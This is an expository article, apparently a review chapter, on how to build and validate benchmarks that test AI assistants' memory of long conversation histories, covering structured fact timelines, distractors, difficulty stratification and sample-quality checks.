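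The published quality ratings do little to settle this. Two annotators rated the conversations on a scale of 1 to 5, with average scores of 4.53 for coherence, 4.57 for realism and 4.64 for depth. The conversations were too long to read in full, so the annotators read 25 turns at the start, 25 in the middle and 25 near the end, plus a few random turns in between. The three blocks make up about 1% of an average ten-million-token conversation, which has 7,757 turns. Conversations of this length also received the highest scores for realism and depth. Annotators who read such samples can judge whether neighbouring messages fit together, but not whether turn 6,000 is consistent with turn 200.

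### Facts first: Spencer's life scripts

Spencer objects that existing benchmarks generate conversations first and extract the answer key afterwards. This is a fair description of LoCoMo, but less fair to LongMemEval and BEAM, which Spencer groups with it. Wu and colleagues settled each LongMemEval answer before anyone wrote the sessions, and Tavakoli and colleagues started BEAM from a plan. Both benchmarks still store their facts as ordinary sentences, so a person or a model has to work out the answers. Spencer stores the facts as structured data, so a program can work out the answers.

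The program generates a timeline of facts about a fictional user from a random seed, a starting number that always produces the same timeline. Each fact has a validity interval, the period during which it is true, and one of five volatility classes, from permanent to ephemeral, that indicate how quickly facts of that kind change. The program also records whether the user states the fact in a chat, sends it in an email or receives it in an email. A received email deserves less trust because the sender may be mistaken or dishonest.

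In this format, the operation becomes two records:

| Fact | Value | Valid from | Valid until |
|---|---|---|---|
| date of father's knee operation | 12 August | 14 March | 20 May |
| date of father's knee operation | 26 August | 20 May | 26 August |

If record i has the value v_i and is valid from s_i until e_i, the correct answer to a question about the current value on date t_q is

a(t_q) = v_i, where s_i ≤ t_q < e_i.

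If the question is asked on 1 May, the answer is 12 August, and if it is asked on 8 July, the answer is 26 August. The earlier record answers a question about the original date. Spencer wrote sets of questions for weeks 3, 6 and 9 of the same histories, and the validity intervals determine the correct answer for each date. With the other three approaches, someone would have to check by hand which answers had changed.

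After the timeline was complete, a language model, Amazon Nova Pro, turned each event into a chat session or an email, working from a list of facts that the text had to include. An automatic check then looked for every listed fact. If one was missing, the model tried again, and after several failures the text stayed in the collection with a warning. The program filled in question templates from the timeline, without using the text. Finally, Spencer tested whether a model could answer the questions from the full text.

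Because this answer key comes from the list of facts, it can't contain errors from misreading a conversation. If the questions leak into training data, a new seed produces a fresh set. The people and places are fictional, so a model can't answer from general knowledge. Spencer cites a diagnostic test with real names on which leading models scored 70–85% without needing the memory under test. The list of facts also lets researchers check what a memory contains before they ask it questions. Comparing stored memories with the timeline, Spencer found that one method of writing memories preserved 84.5% of the facts and another 74.6%.

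The weak point is turning the facts into text, because the automatic check finds missing facts but not invented ones. If Nova Pro adds that the hospital may move the operation again, to September, the answer key doesn't change and its answer becomes doubtful. Spencer found one case of invented material and leaves a systematic search for others to future work. The answer key is therefore correct for the timeline, but it may be wrong for a conversation in which the model didn't follow its instructions.

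Template questions also sound alike, and they can cover only what the records contain. A record can easily hold a date or an employer, but the remark behind the Dr. Seuss question in LoCoMo would be hard to store that way. The collection is also small, with 383 questions about 20 users, and some of the users with nine-week histories share the same basic sequence of work facts.

A designer starting today should probably begin with structured facts for updates, dates and counts, because the other methods make these answers harder to get right. Implied preferences and circumstances still need human writers. The two methods combine well. The program can supply the timeline and the answer key while people write the harder questions and edit the sessions, provided they record every fact they add.

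### Filler in a different style

Pakhomov and colleagues call it a critical flaw that half of LongMemEval's filler comes from other datasets. A ShareGPT chat in which someone pastes forty lines of code looks very different from a short simulated chat about vegetables. A system could learn to skip the ShareGPT chats and search only the simulated ones, and its score would overstate its memory.

This is a reasonable worry, but Pakhomov and colleagues don't measure the effect, and LongMemEval's mix of sessions limits how large it can be. In the example above, a system that recognized every borrowed session could ignore 24 of the 50. It would still have to find the two evidence sessions among the remaining 26, because the other half of the filler comes from the same pipeline as the evidence. Roughly halving the number of sessions doesn't reveal the answer, but it is enough to distort a comparison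 between two systems if only one of them benefits.

Some of the advantage may also be legitimate. Someone who asks for a sorting algorithm usually says little about their own life, so a memory system that records personal facts will skip much of the borrowed filler without using style as a cue. An assistant in real use should also skip such material.

To make filler and evidence sessions harder to tell apart, Pakhomov and colleagues generate both with the same pipeline. At each step they choose at random among several families of models, mainly Gemini and GPT-4, so that no single model's style dominates. This removes the most obvious differences, but it also removes the messages typed by real people, which were ShareGPT's main attraction. The two kinds of session still differ, because a model wrote the evidence sessions around an assigned fact. Human editing can add another difference: if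 annotators rewrite only the evidence sessions in a casual style, phrases like "dad's knee op" become clues to which sessions contain the evidence.

A designer can measure the problem before publishing by giving a model all the sessions without the question and having it rank them by how likely they are to contain evidence. In a history of 50 sessions, an evidence session should be in the top ten 20% of the time by chance. If it is there 60% of the time, something about the session distinguishes it from the filler. Repeating the test with one source of filler at a time shows which source to replace.

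### Stitched-together sessions

Tavakoli and colleagues argue that abrupt changes of topic make stitched-together sessions too easy to tell apart, but they did no experiment to test this. Comparing BEAM and LongMemEval scores can't test it either, because the benchmarks differ in their questions and scoring as well as their coherence.

Real users do change topic abruptly. They ask an assistant about bread on Monday and tax on Tuesday, and the dates already show the system where one session ends and the next begins. A better objection is that the same people and plans don't come up again in a stitched history. A real user whose father was waiting for an operation would mention him in a dozen sessions, in connection with his birthday, his car or a scan on 12 June. A search for the date of the operation would then find many partial matches. In the stitched history above, it finds only the two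 evidence sessions, so the system has little searching left to do.

BEAM avoids this but is odd in a different way. Its million-token conversations average more than a thousand user messages, all about one storyline, such as a trip to Japan or a first investment in real estate. Few people talk to an assistant about one subject for that long. An ordinary history probably falls between the two benchmarks, with several long-running threads and many unrelated requests. A designer could imitate it by planning three or four threads for one person, dividing them into dated sessions and placing unrelated sessions in between.

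A designer could also easily measure how much stitching matters by keeping the evidence and the question the same and building two histories of equal length, one with unrelated filler and one with filler from the same user's life. The difference in accuracy is the effect of the filler. The second history takes far more work to build, because every added session could change the answer. For example, if the father also has a shoulder operation on 5 August, "my father's operation" has two possible dates, although "my father's knee operation" still has only one.

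## Setting levels of difficulty

Adding a shoulder operation on 5 August makes the question about the father's knee operation harder without changing its answer. The designer could also make it harder by adding a year of unrelated sessions or having the hospital change the date three more times. If every sample is about equally hard, the score doesn't show where a system starts to fail. Varying difficulty without a plan can make scores differ for reasons that nobody can identify afterwards.

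### Six ways to make a question harder

The table lists the main parameters that a designer can vary, with their values in the 50-session garden sample.

| Parameter | How to measure it | Garden sample | Why it should matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| History length | tokens or sessions before the question | 50 sessions | there is more text to search, and a memory of fixed size has to leave more out |
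| Evidence sessions | how many the history contains | 2 | one missing fact can make the answer wrong |
| Distance | tokens, sessions or days from the last evidence session to the question | 13 sessions, 49 days | the system may have deleted or condensed old material |
| Distractors | how many there are, and how closely they resemble the evidence | none | a search may return them instead of the evidence |
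| Updates | how often the fact changes | 1 | outdated values compete with the current one |
| Directness | whether the user states the fact, mentions it in passing or only implies it | in passing | the system may not recognize the fact as worth storing |

A memory system's accuracy can fall sharply as the number of evidence sessions rises. On histories of 300 conversations, Pakhomov and colleagues found that Mem0's accuracy was 61% with one evidence message, 38% with three and 25% with six, with each message in a different conversation. If a system retrieved each fact 61% of the time, independently of the others, it would retrieve all of three facts 23% of the time and all of six 5% of the time. Mem0's accuracy fell less than this, perhaps because a search that finds one purchase of some shares tends to find the others. A model that read the full history lost almost no accuracy as the number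 of evidence messages rose.

Filler placed after the evidence increases both the length of the history and the distance between the evidence and the question, so their effects are easy to confuse. *BioMem* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) separated them using medical questions from an existing benchmark, RealMem. Irrelevant sessions were moved within each history, which changed the distance but not the total length. A-MEM, a memory system that stores linked notes, scored above 81% at distances up to 26,000 tokens and 76.7% at the greatest distances, which reached 42,000 tokens. LightMem, another memory system, showed no consistent trend. These distances are short compared with the histories in most current benchmarks, so the effect may not stay small at longer distances.

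Updating a fact several times tests whether a system knows the order of events. In one ConvoMem sample, a quarterly budget starts at $2.5 million, rises to $3 million, falls to $2.8 million and ends at $2.9 million. A system that has stored all four figures without their order has a one in four chance of guessing the current one, compared with one in two after a single update. In Pakhomov and colleagues' logs, the usual problem was that systems found the updates but couldn't tell which was the latest.

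Directness is how plainly the evidence states the fact. To vary it, the designer can keep the question and rewrite the evidence session. The user might say "My father's knee operation is on 12 August", or mention the date while asking about vegetables, or say only that she is driving him to the hospital on the 12th and he won't be kneeling in the garden for a while. The third version needs a careful check, because a reader might not be sure that it refers to an operation. In an extreme case, the user never puts the fact into words. *VoxMem* (Sethu, Holden and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on recorded speech. The models correctly answered 44.5% of questions about changes that speakers stated, but only 3.4% of those about changes in a speaker's tone of voice. Failure to recognize tone, rather than failure to remember it, may explain much of that gap.

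### ConvoMem's evidence counts

Pakhomov and colleagues break ConvoMem's questions down by category and by number of evidence messages:

| Evidence messages | User facts | Assistant facts | Changing facts | Abstention | Preferences | Implicit connections | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,642 | 10,000 | – | 10,000 | 4,982 | 4,236 | 36,860 |
| 2 | 4,405 | 911 | 9,931 | 2,952 | 97 | 2,538 | 20,834 |
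| 3 | 2,170 | 886 | 4,020 | 1,958 | – | 772 | 9,806 |
| 4 | 1,063 | 797 | 2,300 | – | – | – | 4,160 |
| 5 | 802 | 135 | 1,276 | – | – | – | 2,213 |
| 6 | 651 | 16 | 796 | – | – | – | 1,463 |
| Total | 16,733 | 12,745 | 18,323 | 14,910 | 5,079 | 7,546 | 75,336 |

The total number of questions is very large, but some cells contain few. Only 16 questions test assistant facts spread over six messages, so a score near 50% there has a margin of error of about 25 points either way. For the 97 preference questions with two messages, the margin is about 10 points. Pakhomov and colleagues criticize LongMemEval for having only 30 preference questions, but their own smallest cell has about half that number.

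The cells with few questions probably result from how they made the questions. They rejected any multi-message question that a model could still answer with one message missing, and six-message questions are more likely to fail this check than two-message ones. A designer who needs 100 questions in a cell has to set that number in advance and keep generating questions until 100 pass.

The rows of the table are also hard to compare because they contain different mixtures of categories. The one-message row has no questions about changing facts, while 54% of the six-message questions are about changing facts and none are about preferences. Row averages would therefore mix the effect of the evidence count with the effect of the category. Comparing cells within the user-facts column avoids this. Within the changing-facts column, however, the number of updates rises with the evidence count, because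 a six-message question has an original value and up to five changes.

The table leaves out history length because Pakhomov and colleagues set it when they run the test. They place the evidence in histories of 2 to 300 conversations. Their software balances each batch of questions across the lengths, so if the budget runs out early, it won't all have been spent on short histories.

### Strong and weak distractors

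Distractors can vary in type as well as number. In MemOps, Hao and colleagues label distractors by type, such as those about the same target as the question and those containing a stale value, so an evaluator can see which type lowers the score most. *UTILMEM* (Qing, Shi and Vosoughi, 2026) has the most detailed test of how much similarity matters. Its 1,717 samples cover coursework, personal finance, mental health, fitness and company reports.

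UTILMEM's questions require long answers that draw on several sessions. For example, one user wants the full progression of exercises, sets and repetitions from the start of knee rehabilitation to the current routine. Most samples have three to seven evidence sessions. The medians for the five subjects range from three to six, compared with two in LongMemEval's shorter setting. To check that the questions needed several sessions, Qing and colleagues randomly removed evidence in two steps until about half was gone. They kept a question only if two judge models both rated the answer as worse after each step. This check shows that the answer depends on some of the removed sessions, but not that it needs every session.

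To make the strong distractors, a language model took each evidence session, proposed conversations on other topics that would share five to ten of its keywords, and then wrote them at about the same length. One question is about how a runner's body responded as the long runs increased. Its distractor describes a "2.5-hour field test" of a rover's navigation system, with concerns about voltage instead of cramp. A human reader would immediately see that it is irrelevant, but a search for similar text might not rank it below the evidence. The weak distractors are sessions taken from the benchmark's other four subjects, so they are closer to ordinary filler.

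A finished UTILMEM history has roughly 60 to 70 sessions, most of them strong distractors, and averages about 120,000 tokens. Qing and colleagues count 122,000 for LongMemEval's shorter setting, so greater length can't explain why a system scores lower on UTILMEM. The lower score doesn't measure the effect of distractors either, because the two benchmarks also differ in their questions and scoring.

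A model first writes a reference answer from the evidence sessions alone, and this answer counts as 10. The same model then answers from what each memory system retrieves, and two judges rate each of these answers from 1 to 10 relative to the reference. Qing and colleagues convert the average rating r to a percentage, 100 × (r − 1) / 9. They also report the share of answers rated 6 or lower, in which something the user needed was clearly missing or wrong.

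| System | Score | Answers rated 6 or lower |
|---|---|---|
| Search over the original messages, three versions | 58.9–59.3 | 49.2–49.6% |
| A-MEM | 56.0 | 54.4% |
| EverMemOS | 48.4 | 69.0% |
| MemOS | 47.5 | 69.9% |
| LangMem | 40.7 | 80.6% |
| Mem0 with a graph | 18.9 | 97.8% |
| Mem0 | 17.3 | 98.3% |

The simplest method did best, and Mem0, which reduces conversations to short facts, did worst. One of Mem0's failures shows how a strong distractor can cause a wrong answer. A student asked for a summary of AI coursework that included a dataset on kidney disease and a regression exercise about slime. Mem0 retrieved notes from a creative-writing distractor, and the model replied that the student had written a story called *Equation of a Slime*.

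The results partly reflect how Qing and colleagues chose the questions. They kept those whose answers lose detail when sessions are missing, which puts any system that condenses its input at a disadvantage, as they acknowledge. Mem0 might score much better on questions about single facts. Even when the search over original messages had retrieved at least 80% of the evidence sessions, the average rating was only 6.4 to 7.9 out of 10, depending on the subject.

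Qing and colleagues then removed the search step by giving three models all of the evidence, along with 0 to 40 distractors in random positions. With ten distractors, the smallest model scored 18.6 points lower when the distractors were strong than when they were weak, and the largest model scored 8.2 points lower. With 40 strong distractors, the three models scored 47, 56 and 57. With 40 weak ones, they scored between 57 and 60, so similarity hardly mattered for the two larger models at that number of distractors.

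The first few distractors seem to cause most of the drop in scores. About two strong ones were enough to lower each model's score by a quarter. Some of this drop may come from the scoring, because the starting value of 100 is the score for a light paraphrase of the reference answer, not a fresh attempt. Once the input changes, a model may organize its study guide or savings plan differently, and the judges can mark it down for differing from the reference even if it is equally good. The gap between strong and weak distractors is less open to this objection, since both conditions start from the same reference.

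### Stratified and crossed designs

In a stratified design, the designer divides the samples into groups, or strata, by the value of a parameter and decides how many samples each group will have. A benchmark might have 100 questions with one evidence session, 100 with three and 100 with six. A crossed design does this for several parameters at once and fills every combination, so each evidence count occurs equally often at each length.

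Without crossing, two parameters can become confounded, which means that they rise and fall together and nobody can separate their effects. This happens easily with length and evidence count. The longer a history is, the more often the user is likely to have mentioned any given topic, and a question such as "How many hiking trips have I taken?" then needs more sessions. Suppose that a system answers 90% of questions correctly with one evidence session and 50% with six, and that length makes no difference to it at all. The designer writes 100 questions for short histories and 100 for long ones:

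| Histories | Questions with one evidence session | Questions with six | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 80 | 20 | 82% |
| Long | 20 | 80 | 58% |

With 50 questions of each kind at both lengths, the system would score 70% on both. The 24-point drop therefore comes from the change in the mix of questions, though a reader would naturally conclude that the system can't cope with long histories.

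Something similar may have happened in the RealMem data. Li and colleagues grouped its medical questions by the number of earlier sessions, from 2 to 238, so each group contained different questions. A-MEM answered about 95% of the questions perfectly in the group with the shortest histories and about 74% in the group with the longest. The researchers then tested the same 100 questions at three history lengths, with medians of 23,000, 36,000 and 48,000 tokens, by removing irrelevant sessions from before the evidence. With the questions held constant, A-MEM's score rose slightly with length, from 78.3 to 81.7 to 83.0.

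The second experiment doesn't prove that length is harmless, because it only doubled the length, while the first covered a far wider range. Li and colleagues also found that the decline in the first experiment remained after they adjusted for each question's category and evidence count. A fair test would use the same questions with much longer histories.

Sethu and colleagues built their whole benchmark, VoxMem, around this kind of repetition. Each of its 799 questions comes with four histories, from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, which makes 3,196 samples. Each longer history contains all of the shorter one, and the evidence and answer stay the same. Average accuracy fell from 40.1% at 8,000 tokens to 33.0% at 32,000 for five commercial models, and from 26.6% to 21.9% for ten open ones. Harder questions can't explain the fall, because the questions are the same at every length. But the longer histories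 contain more distractors as well as more filler, so the result doesn't show how much of the fall is due to length alone.

A designer can separate the effects of length and distractors by crossing them. Suppose the benchmark has four lengths (10,000, 30,000, 100,000 and 300,000 tokens), three evidence counts (one, three and six sessions) and three distractor levels (none, five weak and five strong). That makes 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 cells. With 96 samples in each cell, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points, and the benchmark needs 36 × 96 = 3,456 histories.

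The designer needs 288 questions, 96 for each evidence count, rather than 3,456, because a program can put the same question and evidence into all 12 combinations of length and distractor level. The distractors should replace filler of the same length, so that adding them doesn't lengthen the history. The shortest history must fit six evidence sessions and five distractors, which limits each session to about 900 tokens.

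Reusing questions makes comparisons between lengths more precise, because an unusually hard question is hard at every length. But the 3,456 results are not independent. One faulty answer key produces 12 faulty results, and the overall average is based on only 288 questions. Comparisons between evidence counts still use different questions. The designer can make these questions more alike by writing them in families, for example by asking how many shares a user owns after one, three or six transactions.

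Running the benchmark takes a lot of compute because the histories average 110,000 tokens. Reading them all in full means processing about 380 million tokens, more than two thirds of them in the longest histories. A smaller plan starts from one basic combination and changes one parameter at a time. It needs 8 cells and 768 histories, but it can't show whether distractors do more harm in a long history than in a short one.

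### A ranking that reverses with time

Difficulty levels matter most when the system that does better at one level does worse at another. Spencer found such a reversal by testing several memory systems after three, six and nine weeks of the same simulated lives. One was a curated map, a size-limited set of notes that a language model maintains by deleting whatever seems least important. Another was a graph that stores people, facts and the links between them, with no size limit.

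| System | Week 3 | Week 6 | Week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size-limited map | 81.2% | 79.6% | 78.4% |
| Graph | 75.9% | 79.0% | 90.4% |

A developer who tested only at week 3 would choose the map, even though the graph scores 12 points higher at week 9. Averaging the three weeks hides this reversal, giving 79.7% for the map and 81.8% for the graph.

Each percentage comes from 324 answers (108 questions, three runs each), but there are only six users. Facts about one user affect many of that user's questions, so the number of users limits how certain the result can be. Spencer calculated how much the graph's lead over the map grew for each user between weeks 3 and 9. The lead grew by an average of 17.3 points, with an increase for five users and no change for one. If time made no difference, an increase and a decrease would be equally likely for each user, and the probability that all five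 changes went the same way would be 2/2⁵, or 0.063, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

A second judge model, from a different company, rescored all the answers. It was stricter, but the average increase was larger, at 24.1 points, and scores rose for all six users. The probability is then 2/2⁶, or 0.031, the smallest value this test can give with six users. The reversal holds under both judges, but with so few users neither result is strong evidence.

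Spencer attributes the reversal to the map's deletions, which is plausible but explains only part of it. On questions about the earliest part of the history, the map fell from 96.3% to 72.2% while the graph rose from 94.4% to 100%. Between weeks 3 and 9, the map lost 9 correct answers overall and the graph gained 47, a swing of 56, but the early questions account for only 16 of these. Most of the swing comes from the graph doing better on other questions, which the map's deletions can't explain. A model that read the full history also improved, from 82.4% to 88.9%, so the later questions may have been easier for any system that kept everything.

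Spencer created both the test and the memory system that scored best at week 9, with 93.2%, and so has a stake in the outcome. The system is a layered design that combines a graph with a curated summary, and Spencer has released it as an open-source library called Veracium. However, Spencer generated the new users with nine-week histories after finalizing the design.

### When a stratum is nearly empty

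A designer who uses an existing dataset is limited to the levels of difficulty it contains. Pan (2026), in *ConvMemory v3*, describes software that checks whether a later message has made a stored memory outdated. To see whether LoCoMo could test this software, Pan had a GPT model examine 100 candidate cases, and it found only 3 genuine updates. The model raised no false alarms on 20 control cases. The software did not reliably improve results on LoCoMo. On Memora, a benchmark built around facts that change, the software raised the share of searches that ranked the current fact first from 45.1% to 95.7%.

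Pan is developing a product for handling updates, and a lack of updates in LoCoMo is a convenient explanation for the product's failure to help there. The audit is also small and covers selected candidates instead of a random sample of the dataset. Still, its finding fits how Maharana and colleagues made LoCoMo, where nobody planned corrections for later questions to test. Pan takes the result as a sign that updates can be rare in real conversation, but language models wrote most of LoCoMo, so it is weak evidence about real users.

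LoCoMo has so few updates that a memory system that never replaces an old fact can score almost the same as one that always does. A designer who wants to test updates has to plan them and decide how many samples will have one, two or more.

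## Checking that each sample is well formed

A question can be hard because it demands a lot from a memory system or because it is faulty. Both lower the score in the same way. After planning the levels of difficulty, the designer has to show that each sample is well formed, meaning that its question has one correct answer, which follows from the stated evidence but not from only part of it.

The table lists eight checks in the order a builder would run them. The first four need only the question and its evidence, so the builder can run them before adding any filler. For each check, the last column shows a fault it would find in some version of the garden sample.

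| Check | How to run it | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| The text contains each planted fact | search the text, or have a model look for the fact | the May session mentions the email to the sister but not the new date |
| The evidence is enough to answer | several models answer from the evidence sessions alone | the May session gives a new date for "the appointment", which could be anything |
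| Every piece of evidence is necessary | remove one session at a time | the May session repeats the old date, so a question about the length of the delay doesn't need the March session |
| Nobody can guess the answer | models answer with no history | the question mentions 26 August |
| No filler contradicts the answer | search each filler session for a different answer | in a June session, the father is already recovering |
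| Dates agree | a program works out every date and compares them | the May session says "Thursday 26 August", which was a Saturday in 2023 |
| Unanswerable questions have no answer | search every session for the missing detail | a filler session names the hospital |
| People agree with the answer key | reviewers answer before they see the key | one reviewer counts a delay of 14 days and another counts 15 |

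A builder who runs only one of these checks will miss many faults. For *MemGym*, a benchmark for the memory of software agents, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked whether a model could solve each coding question, whether distractors caused confusion, and whether the question gave away its answer. A verifier with only one check had a false-positive rate of 62%, where a false positive is a faulty question that passes.

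### Enough evidence

Pakhomov and colleagues start checking ConvoMem's questions before generating the conversations. They confirm that each question has the planned number of evidence messages, that the right speaker says them and that no message repeats another. A model then writes conversations of 80 to 120 messages around the evidence, copying it word for word. The researchers then use a text search to confirm that each evidence message appears exactly once, in the right conversation. A text search would miss many of the facts that LongMemEval's annotators reworded, so a person or a model has to look for them.

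Next, models try to answer each question from the evidence conversations alone. ConvoMem requires several models to each get the answer right at least twice in a row. The repetition is meant to rule out lucky guesses but only partly does. If two models each answer a vague question correctly 70% of the time, the question still passes with a probability of 0.7⁴, or 24%.

Fewer than 5% of ConvoMem's candidates passed every check, so the 75,336 published questions must have come from more than 1.5 million candidates. A low acceptance rate does not guarantee a low error rate. For example, if a generator writes 1,000 candidates, 40 of them sound, and the checks pass all 40 along with 1% of the faulty ones, about 10 of the roughly 50 questions that pass will be faulty.

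ConvoMem's results suggest that the check works less well for open-ended questions. In the shortest histories, of only two conversations, models that read the whole history correctly answered about 95% of the user-fact questions but only about 82% of those about implicit connections, such as the broken ankle. Length can't explain failures in histories that short. The judge model may have applied the rubric differently the second time, or some of these questions may have passed the check by luck.

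Spencer tried a broader version of this check, giving a model the full text of each user's chats and emails. The model answered 215 of 220 questions correctly (97.7%). It failed the other five because the only evidence for the answer was an email from somebody else, such as a relative, and it declined to state the email's contents as fact. Spencer dropped these questions because the same caution protects an assistant against false claims in emails. Rewording them might have been better, since a question like "What date did my aunt's email give for the party?" has a clear answer even if the aunt is wrong.

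A model given the full text can also find a contradiction that the evidence sessions don't contain. But as Spencer points out, it can answer correctly by using a detail that the text generator invented, so success doesn't prove that the planned evidence was enough. And if the history is very long, a failure may only mean that the model couldn't handle the length. The evidence-only condition avoids both problems, but it leaves the filler unchecked.

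### No unnecessary evidence

ConvoMem's share-counting example shows how the removal check works. In separate messages, the user reports buying 50 Nvidia shares, buying 30 more and selling 20, so the correct answer is 60. Removing the first, second or third message changes the answer to 10, 30 or 80 respectively, so all three are necessary.

Removing one message at a time can miss a shortcut, though. The right-hand column below shows what happens if the second purchase is 20 shares instead of 30.

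| Messages the system has | Buy 50, buy 30, sell 20 | Buy 50, buy 20, sell 20 |
|---|---|---|
| All three | **60** | **50** |
| Without the first purchase | 10 | 0 |
| Without the second purchase | 30 | 30 |
| Without the sale | 80 | 70 |
| Only the first purchase | 50 | **50** |

The altered question passes all three removal tests, yet a system that stored nothing after the first purchase would still answer it correctly. To rule this out, the builder has to try every smaller set of messages. Excluding the empty set, there are six such sets for three messages and 62 for six. For counting questions, a program can do the arithmetic without calling a model.

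The answer of 60 also relies on the unstated assumption that the user owned no Nvidia shares to begin with. Changing the first message to "I bought my first 50 shares" would fix this. A model is unlikely to flag this sort of gap because it makes the same assumption as the person who wrote the question.

Questions about updates need a different rule. The May session alone answers the question in the garden sample, so the ordinary removal check would reject it. For changing facts, Pakhomov and colleagues require only that the last message is necessary and that the earlier ones are about the same topic. The builder can also check that the earlier session supports the outdated answer. With the May session removed, a model should answer "12 August". If it says that it doesn't know, the March session isn't clear enough to mislead anyone, and the sample doesn't test updating.

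### Answering without the history

A model that answers correctly without the conversation history either guessed the answer or already knew it. Preference questions are especially easy to guess. In one ConvoMem example, a user who has praised the web framework React asks what to use for a dashboard, and the rubric rewards recommending React. Many assistants would recommend React to a user they knew nothing about. The question would be a much better test if the user preferred an obscure framework.

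Prior knowledge is a bigger problem when a benchmark uses real people, products or events. Leading models scored 70% to 85% from prior knowledge on the diagnostic test that Spencer cites. That test is a part of MemGym with research questions based on academic papers and Wikipedia. To remove this advantage, Xu and colleagues had a model pick out the people, organizations, methods, numbers and years and invent a replacement for each. A program then made the same substitutions in the questions, answers, documents and distractors. After this change, the scores of models without memory fell to near zero.

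The figure of 70% to 85% does not apply to conversation benchmarks in general, because a model would not normally have learned the details of an invented person's life in training. The risk is greater for a benchmark like DialSim, which, as Pakhomov and colleagues describe it, tests memory on transcripts of television shows that models may have seen in training. A model can also guess some details of an invented life. For example, ConvoMem's Emma is about to study computer science, and a model could guess correctly that she is going to Stanford. Once a benchmark is public, models may also be trained on its questions, which is a likely reason if a new model does much better than an old one when neither is given the conversation history.

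Hu and colleagues gave each EverMemBench question to four leading models without the group chats. They rejected a question only if most of the models answered it correctly and with high confidence, so an occasional lucky guess among the four options would not rule it out. They then ran GPT-4.1-mini on the finished benchmark, again without the chats, and concluded that it scored no better than chance, which they put at 25%.

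Chance is the wrong comparison for some of the questions. The single-fact questions offer no options, so a blind guess should almost never succeed, yet the model got 15% of them right (32 of 213). Some may be yes-or-no questions about whether something happened. On multiple-choice questions about updated policies, the model scored only 7.8%, well below chance, so the wrong options must look more attractive than the right one. A system that scores 25% on those questions therefore does much better than one with no memory.

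Abstention questions need separate treatment because a model with no history will usually say that it doesn't know, which is the right response. Spencer's control system had no memory and scored 15.2%. Three of the 20 question templates for the generated users (15%) test abstention or resistance to false claims in emails, and correct answers to those questions would account for almost the whole score.

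### Conflicts, dates and missing answers

Once the filler is in place, the builder has to check that it hasn't changed the answer. Hu and colleagues divided each project's chats into segments and tested those that were not supposed to contain the evidence. They gave a model one segment at a time and had it choose an answer to the question. A segment passed if the answer was wrong. Otherwise, they asked the question again with "cannot determine" as an option and had the model explain its choice. A human reviewer then checked the segments that still led to the right answer.

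This check finds segments that repeat the evidence, but misses segments that contradict it. If a June message says that the operation has moved again, to 9 September, a model reading that message will choose "9 September". The rule above counts that as a wrong choice, so the segment passes. The builder therefore also has to check whether each segment supports any *other* answer. Testing one segment at a time also misses evidence that is split across sessions. For example, one session might say that the operation is on the user's birthday and another that her birthday is 26 August.

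Date checks are the easiest to automate. A program can list every date in a session, work out expressions such as "next Tuesday" from the session's timestamp, and check the weekdays. It can also check that the question comes after the last session and that nobody describes an event before it happens. In EverMemBench's pipeline, a program similarly rejects messages sent outside working hours, and a model checks that nobody declares a task finished before its deadline. The pipeline tries twice to repair a faulty day of chat before flagging it for human review.

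The builder also has to decide how to count durations. The period from 12 August to 26 August is 14 days, or 15 if both ends count, or 10 working days. The builder should either specify in the question which count is wanted or write an answer key that accepts every reasonable answer to "how many days".

For an abstention question, the check must cover the whole history. ConvoMem gives models only the related conversations and rejects the question if any model gives a specific answer. Passing this check shows that the detail is missing from those conversations, but up to 300 others go unchecked. A builder can cover them all by asking a model, one session at a time, whether the session states or implies the missing detail. The false-premise questions that Wu and colleagues use to test abstention are especially likely to be answered by accident. In the garden sample, such a question might ask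 about the *mother's* knee operation. If a borrowed filler chat mentions a mother's operation, the question has an answer, because nothing marks that chat as written by someone else.

### Human review

Different models can make the same mistakes, so people have to check the samples too. The reviewers for EverMemBench started with the questions that the automatic checks had flagged and spot-checked the rest. They judged whether a person would ask the question, whether the answer was unambiguous, whether the wrong options were tempting and whether the evidence was sufficient. Questions that failed either went through the whole process again or were removed from the benchmark.

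Reviewers should answer each question before they see the key. Someone who has just read "14 days" is likely to find 14 days convincing. At least two people should review each sample independently, and the builder should report how far their agreement exceeds chance. A common measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of samples on which two reviewers agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each reviewer marks 90% of samples as sound and they agree on 90%, that looks impressive. But by chance alone they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, so κ is only 0.44. They mostly agree that good samples are good, and they often disagree about which ones are faulty.

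A benchmark of 75,000 questions has too many to review by hand, but a random sample gives a usable estimate of the error rate. If reviewers find 6 faulty questions among 100, the true rate is probably between 3% and 12%. If they find none, it is probably below about 3%. The sample has to come from the finished benchmark, because the error rate among rejected candidates can't be used to estimate the rate among the questions that remain.

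### Reading a low evidence-only score

Testing the same questions with another model or prompt often shows whether a low evidence-only score comes from hard reasoning or faulty samples. In 2024, GPT-4o correctly answered 87.0% of LongMemEval's 500 questions from the evidence sessions, and 92.4% when it first wrote notes on each session. The samples were identical, so the extra 27 correct answers came from better reading. The remaining 38 questions might be faulty, too hard for GPT-4o or wrongly marked. The other four models that Wu and colleagues tested, all smaller open ones, scored between 65% and 85%, and their lower scores reflect the models' limits more than problems with the questions.

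The evidence-only score is also a fairer baseline than 100%. With notes, GPT-4o scored 64.0% on the full histories of the shorter setting. That is 36 points below 100%, but the history lowered its score by about 28 points.

EverMemBench shows how easily such a score can mislead. Its tables report 26% accuracy on multi-hop questions, which need several facts in sequence, for Gemini 3 Flash reading the full history. The abstract of the latest version instead says that accuracy on these questions is only 26% even when models receive the evidence.

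| Model | Multi-hop, full history | Multi-hop, evidence only | Durations, full history | Durations, evidence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.4% | 98.0% | 7.0% | 60.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.0% | 37.3% | 1.7% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.5% | 88.4% | 45.0% | 54.3% |

GPT-4.1-mini answered 244 of the 249 multi-hop questions from the evidence, so a fairly small model can answer nearly all of them. Llama 4 Scout's score of 37% reflects caution more than difficulty. Hu and colleagues saw it refuse or hedge because it treated the extracts as incomplete. *Propose, Verify, Commit* (2026) gives further evidence that the questions can be answered from a full history. The best of the six methods it tested scored 74.7% on the same 249 questions, while none of the others exceeded 4%.

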